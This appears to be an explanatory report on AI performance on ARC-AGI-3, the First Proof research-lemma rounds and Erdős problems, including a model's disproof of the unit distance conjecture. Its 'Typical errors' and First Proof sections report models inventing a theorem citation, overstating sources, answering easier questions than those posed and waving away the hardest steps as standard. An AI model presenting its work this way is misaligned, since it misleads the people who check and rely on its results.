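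The harness also cannot explain most of the progress since July. With the same two kinds of help, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored nearly 100% on the hidden games, which are harder. OpenAI's July setup may have differed from ARC Prize's adapter in its details, but probably not enough to account for a gap of 60 points.

The dispute matters more for the ranking of models than for the broad claim. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels completed, so even a score of 62.7% means that Astra completed, on average, at least that weighted share of the levels in games with hidden rules. That score is also above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although the estimate was for the easier games.

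Several perfect or nearly perfect scores deserve less weight. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 99% with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, and NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% with its own agent system. Both systems played the 25 public games, which anyone can study in advance. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

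### Did the developers train for the test?

Keeping the puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still prepare it for that kind of puzzle. In a simple method the foundation describes, a model invents and solves new puzzles in the ARC style, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble several that the model has practised.

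ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it cannot tell whether it was intentional. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours. But in its reasoning the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's designers assign to those numbers. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

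Contest teams openly prepare for the puzzles. NVARC, the 2025 winner, trained on artificially generated ones. Chollet's developer-aware definition counts a task as new only if the developers had not foreseen it either. The developers had not seen the hidden puzzles, but they knew the format and could practise on its usual elements, so under this definition the 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence about new types of problem.

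ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. The foundation designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones and gave them largely different mechanics. It also says that its official results should cover only models that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it has no obvious way to enforce this. Its account of Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. Either such training or a much better model could explain the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

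The contest results provide a little evidence that AI systems can solve novel problems. The foundation shares the contest's games with only a few partners, and the programs run offline, so a leak is unlikely. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won with 72.56%. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, was not trained on the test games. It learned each game only while playing, by trying a few actions at a time and keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. However, the system was built for ARC, and one of the two versions Frieder selected for final scoring used a model further trained by reinforcement learning.

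Practice on similar games can teach a system good habits, such as trying each key once and noting what moves, but not the rule of a hidden game unless a practice game had nearly the same rule. People bring similar habits to the games. Most of the human testers had presumably played video games before, and their results are not generally discounted for it.

### Are all the puzzles one category?

A sceptic can accept that no system had encountered these particular rules before and still object that every rule uses the same few basic concepts. On this view, an ARC puzzle is a new arrangement of familiar parts, and solving it is only a search through possible arrangements.

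The evidence for this is good on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. His small model, which started with no prior knowledge, solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half of training. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, went further and used no neural network. Their program has the basic concepts built in and searches for the shortest combination of them that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. For those puzzles, at least, people had supplied all the concepts and the program only had to combine them.

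But a solver that has the necessary parts still has to find the right way to combine them. With 30 basic operations, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, possible sequences of four, and most puzzles also require choosing which objects to apply them to. The program with built-in notions failed on almost seven-eighths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although it had the notions that the designers considered sufficient. In the games, the player also has to discover the goal and must act to get any information.

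If the objection relies only on the shared notions, it also implies that chess, plumbing and packing a suitcase are one type of problem, since all three involve objects, space and counting. Few people would call them that. Under Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis, people, too, only recombine basic patterns.

A better version of the objection is that the games are tidy. ARC Prize acknowledges that they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that each has a fixed goal chosen by a person. The designers also made sure that people could finish each game, usually in a few minutes. Success therefore shows that a system can discover rules someone put there to be found. It is little evidence that the system can devise a concept nobody had before, which is why the foundation is planning a fourth version about invention.

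The broad claim is that a machine cannot even solve a problem whose rules have no close precedent in its training. Whether the hidden games are such problems depends mainly on what OpenAI and other developers trained their models on, which outsiders cannot check. As with the contest problems, a sceptic who treats all the games as one familiar kind of problem cannot also cite the March scores of less than 1% as failures on unfamiliar problems.

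## First Proof: unpublished lemmas from working mathematicians

Mathematicians spend much of their time proving lemmas, the minor theorems needed to prove a larger result. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians made a test of AI called First Proof from ten questions of this kind in their own research. They had already proved every answer in about five pages or less but had not published the proofs. They posted the questions on 5 February and kept their proofs encrypted until 13 February, so anyone with an AI system had about a week to try.

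First Proof's design is stricter than a contest's. Each question arose because a researcher needed the answer, and developers lack the large stock of similar problems that they can train on for contests. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said they wanted problems that required some originality and not just a mash-up of standard techniques (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof* that they first tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and kept only those for which the models turned up no existing answer. The first round was looser than a contest in one respect, because nobody supervised the systems or officially marked their proofs.

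### The first round

| Entrant | Problems probably solved | Human help | Who judged the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models (GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 9, 10 | Standard prompts from the organisers, who reported the best attempts | The author of each problem |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Staff suggested strategies to retry, asked for clarifications and sometimes picked the best attempt | Experts whose feedback OpenAI used |
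| Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | None while it wrote the proofs; staff chose between two versions | At least two mathematicians per problem, some with ties to Google |

The organisers' account confirms only the first row. They did not grade the outside entries or check how much people had helped, so the other two rows are the companies' own counts. OpenAI at first thought it had a sixth proof, for Problem 2, but withdrew it in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Together, the two companies' lists cover eight problems, which matches the "maybe eight" that the mathematician Daniel Litt gave in Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026).

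OpenAI's help weakens its result as evidence of what a machine can do alone. Staff suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and recognising a fruitful strategy is part of the mathematics. Aletheia's result is better evidence because the agent worked without such help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the questions unchanged and never replied to the agent. Aletheia also gave no answer to the four problems it couldn't solve, while the public models produced confident proofs for every problem.

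The disputed proof is Aletheia's answer to Problem 8, which is about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces in four dimensions. Five of seven experts accepted it. The seven largely agreed about what the proof contained but disagreed on whether its vaguer steps were good enough for a journal.

Some of the solved problems were less novel than the organisers had intended. A nearly identical proof of Problem 9 already existed. For Problem 10, a public model found a faster algorithm than the one by the problem's author, Tammy Kolda, but she traced its main idea to an earlier paper that the model had not cited.

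Problem 7 is better evidence, because one of the organisers, Shmuel Weinberger, had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book before he and two colleagues solved it. The problem is whether a space with certain properties can exist. Aletheia's proof assumes that it can, and compares it with a standard space through a map that wraps one around the other a whole number of times. The proof then shows that this number must be even but also that it must be 1 or −1, which is a contradiction, so no such space exists. A second version of Aletheia produced an invalid proof of the same result, with an error that *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls "highly concealed".

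### The second round

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) set ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. Each system had 24 hours, received no human input, and could use only publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia. Thirty experts refereed the proofs, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

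| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| A harness from UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro without a harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus, a harness from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed six of them. It might also have passed Problem 6, which its main model solved, but server errors left it without an answer. Technical faults also disrupted Momus.

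Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on slightly weaker models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten. This makes the set harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas would be. The contributors also wrote down what was new in their proofs and how hard they thought the problems were, so a sceptic can consult a judgement of each problem's novelty that was made before the test results were known.

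### What four of the lemmas needed

To make a Möbius band, one gives a strip of paper a half-twist and glues the ends together. In a paper published in 2025, Richard Schwartz proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide, which settled a conjecture from 1977. For Problem 2, he replaced the paper with triangles that each get shorter along the edge of the strip and longer on their other two sides, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

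Schwartz's main idea was to find two straight lines across the strip that are perpendicular in the finished band, like the strokes of a T. Comparing lengths then gives the limit. He expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to prove the new version fairly quickly, and said a correct proof unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. By the standards of the broad claim, this was a new instance, although the systems still had to recognise that the old proof was relevant and translate it to the new problem.

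Problem 5 concerns something like a string, fixed at both ends, that moves at random and gets an extremely sharp push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether it can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The three contributors spent four to five weeks on the problem. They considered the push too irregular for the classical methods, such as using Girsanov's theorem to compare a random process that has a push with the same process without it. They used a newer method with weaker requirements to prove that there is at most one pattern.

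ProofCouncil first proved an estimate limiting the effect of the push, which allowed the comparison based on Girsanov's theorem to work. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and it established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors' proof had. Its ingredients were known, and the contributors had used one of them in a different way. Of the June results, this is the strongest evidence against the view that AI systems can only follow a proof they have read.

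Problem 3 is easiest to explain with shareholders. Suppose each shareholder in a company independently votes yes with probability p. For which values of p is there always at least a probability p that the yes voters hold at least a fraction p of the shares, however the shares are divided? The value 0.4 fails. With three equal shareholders, at least two would have to vote yes, and the probability of that is

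3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

The contributors' main idea was to connect the question with an almost 40-year-old conjecture about which groups of numbers have sums of zero or more. They could then use a known partial result on that conjecture to prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. None of the systems made the connection. ProofCouncil passed anyway because it ruled out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. It also proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a family of fractions, such as 2/7, that appeared to be new. Nobody has a complete answer, and the contributors suspect that finding one may be as hard as proving the conjecture.

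No system came close to solving Problem 4, from Larry Guth, which is about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. The map may stretch a surface in one direction if it shrinks the surface enough in another. Guth proved that if the first box is much thinner than the second, either the product of its two longest sides or its total volume must be large enough to make up for it. His new step was to choose a rectangle in the second box, take the region of the first box that the map sends there, and study the space around that region. The way that space is connected forces the region to have at least a certain area.

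Guth had needed about two weeks for this, working on it a third of the time. ProofCouncil found some of his ideas but not the most novel one, and reported that its proof was incomplete. GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, which it attributed to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem.

Lauren Williams, another organiser, doubted that the unsolved problems were necessarily harder. She thought they might be further from published work (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). That would fit Chollet's view that familiarity matters more than complexity, but three unsolved problems are too few to establish it.

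### Typical errors

The models often claimed more than their sources supported, and GPT-5.5 Pro's invented theorem was an extreme case. In the first round, GPT-5.2 Pro answered Problem 1 by citing a note on the website of Martin Hairer, who wrote the problem, as a detailed proof, but the note was only a short sketch. Other citations overstated a real theorem. GPT-5.5 Pro failed on the randomly moving string because it cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, and the exceptions were the main difficulty.

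Models also answered an easier question than the one posed. Problem 3 of the first round was to find a random process that settles into a given set of probabilities and whose rules do not use the formula for those probabilities. The models gave a standard method that uses the formula.

The June referees noticed that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail and then dismissed the hardest one as following from "standard arguments", which makes the proofs slow to check. For example, three experts accepted Aletheia's other proof of Problem 8, but Google downgraded it after a closer reading. The counts from the first round, which had no formal refereeing, are therefore less reliable than those from June.

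### The third round

The organisers ran a third round in October, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. The best scores in the three rounds were:

| Round (2026) | Maximum length of the human proofs | Public models without a harness | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 5 pages | 2 | 6, one of them disputed (Aletheia) |
| June | 8 pages | 5 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 6 (ProofCouncil) |
| October | 12 pages | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |

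The problems were different each time, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the longer proofs give no reason to think the later sets were easier. First Proof (2026) reported that at least one system solved each of the ten October problems. It also reported that running OpenAI's model cost $36, down from $117 in June. Citation had improved but was still poor, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate references.

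The other systems did worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports scores of 4 for the harness MerLean, 3 for Anthropic's Siege and 0 for Humanize, which used an openly available model. Siege abstained on five problems in a round that penalised wrong answers. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but scored three points less than that model did alone. A harness can evidently lower a model's score, though some of the gap may also be luck, since there were only ten problems and one attempt at each.

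### What the lemmas leave untested

In every round, people chose the questions and supplied the definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that they tested only the last and best-defined stage of research. They point out that before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics.

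The people who set a question can supply much of its novelty, as they did with Problem 7 of the June round. All four systems passed it, but it asked about an object that its contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, and his colleagues had already defined. Sarkar had written beforehand that the novelty lay in the definition, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it.

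A lemma that its author could prove in a few pages may also be close to known methods. The organisers tried to exclude problems with an answer in the literature, but Schwartz's problem was a deliberate variation on a published theorem. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics". The description is fair in that the solutions were unpublished, but not every problem needed a new method.

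As in a contest, entrants also knew that a short solution existed. Unsolved problems offer no such assurance. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of 68 unsolved problems on a budget of $300 each. The comparison is rough, because the model also had to write its proofs in Lean and Bloom had selected the problems partly for their difficulty.

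## Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture

The unsolved problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* come from a collection of more than 1,000 that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed. Bloom tracks them on a website, and AI companies have used his list to test their systems. The problems vary enormously in difficulty. Some have occupied specialists for decades, while others stayed open mainly because hardly anyone had tried them. A report that AI has solved an Erdős problem is therefore hard to assess without knowing which problem it was and what the solution required.

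### From literature search to a surprising proof

The first systems to produce new mathematics with language models searched for better examples instead of writing proofs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) had a model write short programs, scored them automatically and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. AlphaEvolve (2025) does the same with longer programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. People still had to turn each problem into a score that the system could raise, as one would expect from Roitblat's argument.

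Mathematicians who study the ways of shuffling a deck of cards have also used AlphaEvolve to find especially complicated cases. It found an example, and when they analysed the program it had produced, they recognised high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked it to look for, in a structure that specialists had known for 50 years.

In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president of science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Mathematicians soon pointed out that all the solutions had already been published, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom told The New York Times that the search was still useful, because one of the papers was in German and he would never have found it himself. But finding a published solution is not evidence against the broad claim. The episode also showed that a problem can be listed as open because the person who keeps the list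 has not seen the solution.

The January 2026 solution was new, though Tao said it used widely known methods. Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who has no formal training in the subject, obtained it from GPT-5.2 Pro. When the model's proof did not quite do what they wanted, they nudged it in a new direction, then had another AI system, Aristotle, check the result in a formal language. Bloom said he would advise a graduate student with the same solution to submit it to a journal. Tao compared the AI to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test. He added that mathematicians had agreed on what the problem was asking only about a month earlier, so the length of time it had been open was little evidence of its difficulty.

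Problem 1196, which Price solved with ChatGPT in April, was harder to dismiss. Erdős posed it in 1966 about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. The model left it in its original form, but according to Tao, its proof implicitly established a link between numbers and probability.

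Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he also called it a "Book Proof", a reference to Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Litt called it "reasonably interesting", which was higher praise than he had given earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. The model did not use the specialists' usual approach, but few people outside the specialty had heard of the problem.

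### How many pairs can be one unit apart?

The unit distance problem is much better known. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* introduces it with nine dots on a sheet of paper. The goal is to place them so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. A straight line gives eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12, six along the rows and six along the columns.

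Nine dots can form more pairs one inch apart than they do in a grid. We can take a triangle with one-inch sides and add two shifted copies of it, placed so that each corner and its two copies also form a triangle with one-inch sides. These new triangles are tilted relative to the original so that no dots coincide. This gives 18 pairs, nine within the original triangle and its copies and nine between them. But Erdős wanted to know what happens when the number of dots, n, is very large.

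A plain square grid gives about 2n pairs. In 1946 Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal steps also have length 1. If neighbouring dots are 1/5 apart, for example, moving three dots across and four up covers a distance of exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* compares two such spacings for a grid of 16 by 16 dots:

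| Spacing | Dots one unit away from a dot in the middle of a large grid | Pairs in a 16 by 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The last spacing works because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². It gives each dot more neighbours, but they are more steps away, so more of them fall outside a small grid. In a larger grid it does better than a spacing of 1/5, and even larger grids can use finer spacings.

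With the best spacing for each size, Erdős's grid has at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a fixed positive number. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In symbols, if ν(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, then for some fixed C and all large n

ν(n) ≤ n^(1 + C/log log n)

Log log n grows without limit, but very slowly. It is about 2.6 when n is a million and 5.4 when n is 1 followed by 100 zeros. The extra term in the exponent therefore shrinks towards zero, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots.

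Mathematicians could prove only a much weaker bound. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two dots share at most two neighbours, and Erdős deduced from this that ν(n) grows no faster than n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to the order of n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered the exponent since.

Most experts nevertheless believed the conjecture. Nobody had improved on the grid in decades, and mathematicians had proved that an even tighter limit holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and later $500. In April 2026 Bloom put the problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial.

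On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model had shown that for some fixed δ greater than zero, and for infinitely many n,

ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ)

Because δ stays the same while C/log log n shrinks, this eventually exceeds Erdős's limit for any C. The model gave no value for δ. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin received the proof on a Friday night and had decided by Monday to write up an improvement. His paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), shows that δ can be 0.014. A public table, *Erdős unit distance exponent*, lists later refinements by people working with ChatGPT that raise δ to about 0.036. Sawin also showed that this method cannot raise δ beyond about 0.243, so closing the gap to 4/3 would need another idea.

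### The construction

To see what the model did, it helps to look at why Erdős's grid works. We can treat the dot a steps across and b steps up as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind, with a and b whole, are called Gaussian integers. The distance between two dots is the size of their difference, so Erdős needed many Gaussian integers of the same size, and he could get them by factorising. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Picking one factor from each pair and multiplying always gives a number of size √65, for instance

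(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns produces all 16 neighbours in the table. Each additional prime that splits this way doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes keep getting larger, so each doubling requires a bigger increase in the number of dots than the last, and the advantage fades.

The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. The proof in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* has five main steps:

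1. **Use number fields of growing degree.** A number field is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Its degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The numbers a + bi form a field of degree 2. Adding √3 gives a + bi + c√3 + di√3, which has degree 4, and 13 now splits into four factors instead of two. In the fields that the model chose, each of t fixed primes splits as far as the degree allows. If the degree is 2f, there are tf pairs of factors and 2^(tf) ways to pick one from each pair.
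2. **Turn each field into a high-dimensional lattice.** The whole numbers of a large field crowd together in the plane, but each has other versions, in which the added roots are swapped for their counterparts, such as √3 for −√3. The number 7 − 4√3 is about 0.07, while its other version, 7 + 4√3, is about 13.9. With f versions as coordinates, the numbers form a regular lattice in a space of 2f dimensions.
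3. **Find many shifts of length 1.** Dividing a number by its mirror image, in which i becomes −i, gives a number of size 1. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = 3/5 + (4/5)i. In these fields the result has size 1 in every version, so adding it to a lattice point moves every coordinate by exactly 1. These shifts are the lattice's useful symmetries.
4. **Limit the losses.** In larger fields some choices of factors no longer correspond to an actual number, which could cancel the gain. Work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from 1964 supplies an endless tower of fields, each contained in the next, in which the losses grow no faster than H^f for some fixed H. With enough primes, 2^t is larger than H, and at least (2^t/H)^f shifts remain.
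5. **Project the lattice onto the plane.** Keep the lattice points in a bounded region, placed so that enough of the shifts lead from one point in the region to another. Then plot only the first coordinate of each point. No two points land on the same spot, and any two that differed by one of the shifts end up one unit apart.

A simplified example shows why the exponent stays above 1. Suppose each increase of f by 1 multiplied the number of dots by 1,000 and the number of neighbours of each dot by 2. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, a set of n dots would have about n^0.1 neighbours per dot, and so roughly n^1.1 pairs, however large n became. The real increases add far less to the exponent, but they too keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

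In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), Tao places this construction and Erdős's at opposite ends of a range. He places between them a simpler construction that mathematicians later found with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. It needs only i and the square roots of many primes.

| Construction | Primes used | Degree of the number field | Exponent of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős (1946) | More and more | Fixed | 1 + c/log log n |
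| Claude Mythos (2026) | More and more | Growing | 1 + c/log log log n |
| OpenAI's model (2026) | Fixed | Growing | 1 + δ |

Nobody could have found the answer by drawing dots. Understanding AI built a small pattern in a similar way, and its 1,345 points form 5,916 unit-distance pairs, while an ordinary grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. Tao notes that the constant c in Erdős's exponent, 1 + c/log log n, can be as close as one likes to log 2 (about 0.69). If we compare only the formulas, an exponent of 1.014 overtakes Erdős's when n, the number of points, has more than 10²¹ digits.

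### Checking that the success was clean

The disproof does well on all three conditions for a clean success: a correct solution, no leak and no decisive idea from a person.

Nine mathematicians checked the argument. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version, followed by comments from each of them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two results from the earlier literature. The proof is very unlikely to have leaked to the model, because most specialists believed the conjecture that the model disproved.

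People chose the problem and later improved the exposition, but they did not suggest the method. OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics, and was working through a collection of Erdős problems. The company has published the prompt, which another AI system wrote. The prompt asks for a proof or disproof of Erdős's bound, without indicating which is right, and does not mention number fields. OpenAI has also published the model's final answer word for word, but only an abridged version of its reasoning.

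In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the sceptical essayist vzocca accepts the proof but attributes it largely to luck. On this view, a language model combines fragments without regard to truth, so it produces a correct proof in the same way as it produces a false date of birth. Only the nine mathematicians could tell the difference, and nobody knows how many wrong proofs the model wrote for each right one.

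OpenAI has answered part of this. After confirming the proof, it measured how often its models solved the problem, and Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest computing budget. That success rate on a long proof is hard to attribute to luck. An automatic grading system had also given the proof a high confidence rating before any mathematician looked at it, so people did not do all the checking. The essay is right that the failures on other problems matter. OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of problems in the collection that the model failed to solve, so the disproof is much better evidence of the model's capability than of its reliability.

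### Were the tools new?

The model used existing tools and did not present them as new. Its answer begins with "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument". Alon and colleagues trace the other main ingredients to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used small primes that split to find special elements of a number field, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many chosen primes split. Others had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions.

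Even the overall strategy resembles one from a nearby subject, called the tensor power trick. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, explains it with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}. Adding its members in pairs gives 26 different results, and subtracting them gives 25. Replacing single numbers with lists of d members of the set changes the counts to 26^d and 25^d, so the gap widens as d grows. The unit distance construction likewise starts from a small gain and magnifies it by raising the dimension, although doing this in the plane is much harder.

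Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Bloom thought some geometers might be disappointed because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which the counterexample did not provide.

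Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard objected that the AI's paper did not credit closely related ideas in the literature. A person who left out such references would seem to have had the ideas independently, she wrote, but a model is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work. Her co-author Victor Wang thought the model's reasoning probably showed that it had drawn on the papers by Hajir and his colleagues.

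Within days, specialists traced the main steps of the proof to earlier work. This is consistent with the revised claim that AI systems solve open problems only where existing techniques suffice.

### Was it new to use them here?

Nobody had applied these tools to unit distances before, and the step that made them work was hard to spot. Alon and colleagues identify this step as letting the degree of the field grow without limit. A mathematician generalising Erdős's grid would naturally replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system, but Sawin explains in his comments that any such system gives Erdős's bound again. Someone who tried degree 2, then 4, then 8 would see no improvement and would have no reason to expect one from letting the degree keep growing.

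Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had looked for a counterexample himself, using a varying family of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of letting the degree grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Anyone trying it would also have to choose how large the primes should be, how many to use and how big a region to cut out, with no sign of being on the right track. He warned against calling a proof obvious once it is complete.

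His colleague Arul Shankar singled out two changes of perspective. Erdős had fixed the field and varied the primes, and the model did the reverse, which is routine in some specialties of number theory. The model then used a tower of fields of increasing degree, which is much less common in problems set in a space of fixed dimension, such as the plane. Shankar called the proof very human but extremely ingenious, and concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

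The published reasoning partly supports him. Most of it tries to build a counterexample, moving quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. One passage suggests that the best arrangements may involve numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". According to Shankar, the model worked towards the proof quite methodically once it reached the crucial idea.

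Roitblat predicted that models could not solve insight problems that had no known answer. The unit distance problem is a good candidate for a counterexample, because the solution depended on seeing Erdős's grid as one member of a much larger family and varying the feature that everyone had held fixed. Roitblat could reply that, as he has conceded, a model might pick out a suitable argument published for another purpose. That would account for the towers of fields, which were already in the literature, but not for the decision to look for unit distances in them, which nobody had recommended in print.

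By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had used a construction related to the model's to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Under the definition of a new concept as something that others can then use, the model deserves some credit, although the mathematicians adopted a way of combining known objects rather than an object the model had defined.

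### Would people have found it?

Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had set out to look for one a month earlier and had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the AI's solution. But she adds that they had no particular reason to try. According to Bloom, finding it would have required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős had repeatedly said was true, persist with other number fields, and know enough of the relevant theory to recognise that existing theorems would complete the argument.

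Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something, but guessed that such cases would prove less rare than people thought. He sees two likely reasons for them: specialists may settle on a wrong belief about the answer, and they may not know the field that contains the right tool. A language model is less likely to have the second problem because it has read widely. It can also spend a long time on an approach that will probably fail.

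Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France and Cambridge, proposed judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. This only settles whether to prove or disprove the conjecture, but it is valuable, since Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. He thought a mathematician could make significant inroads after a second general hint. A third, suggested by Sawin, was to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that the whole series would be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related Erdős problem, on the number of different distances, would need quite a bit longer a series.

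Later AI results show how much a hint can help. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos on the problem in a harness that ran several copies separately and passed a summary of their ideas to further copies. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's, but also found OpenAI's route.

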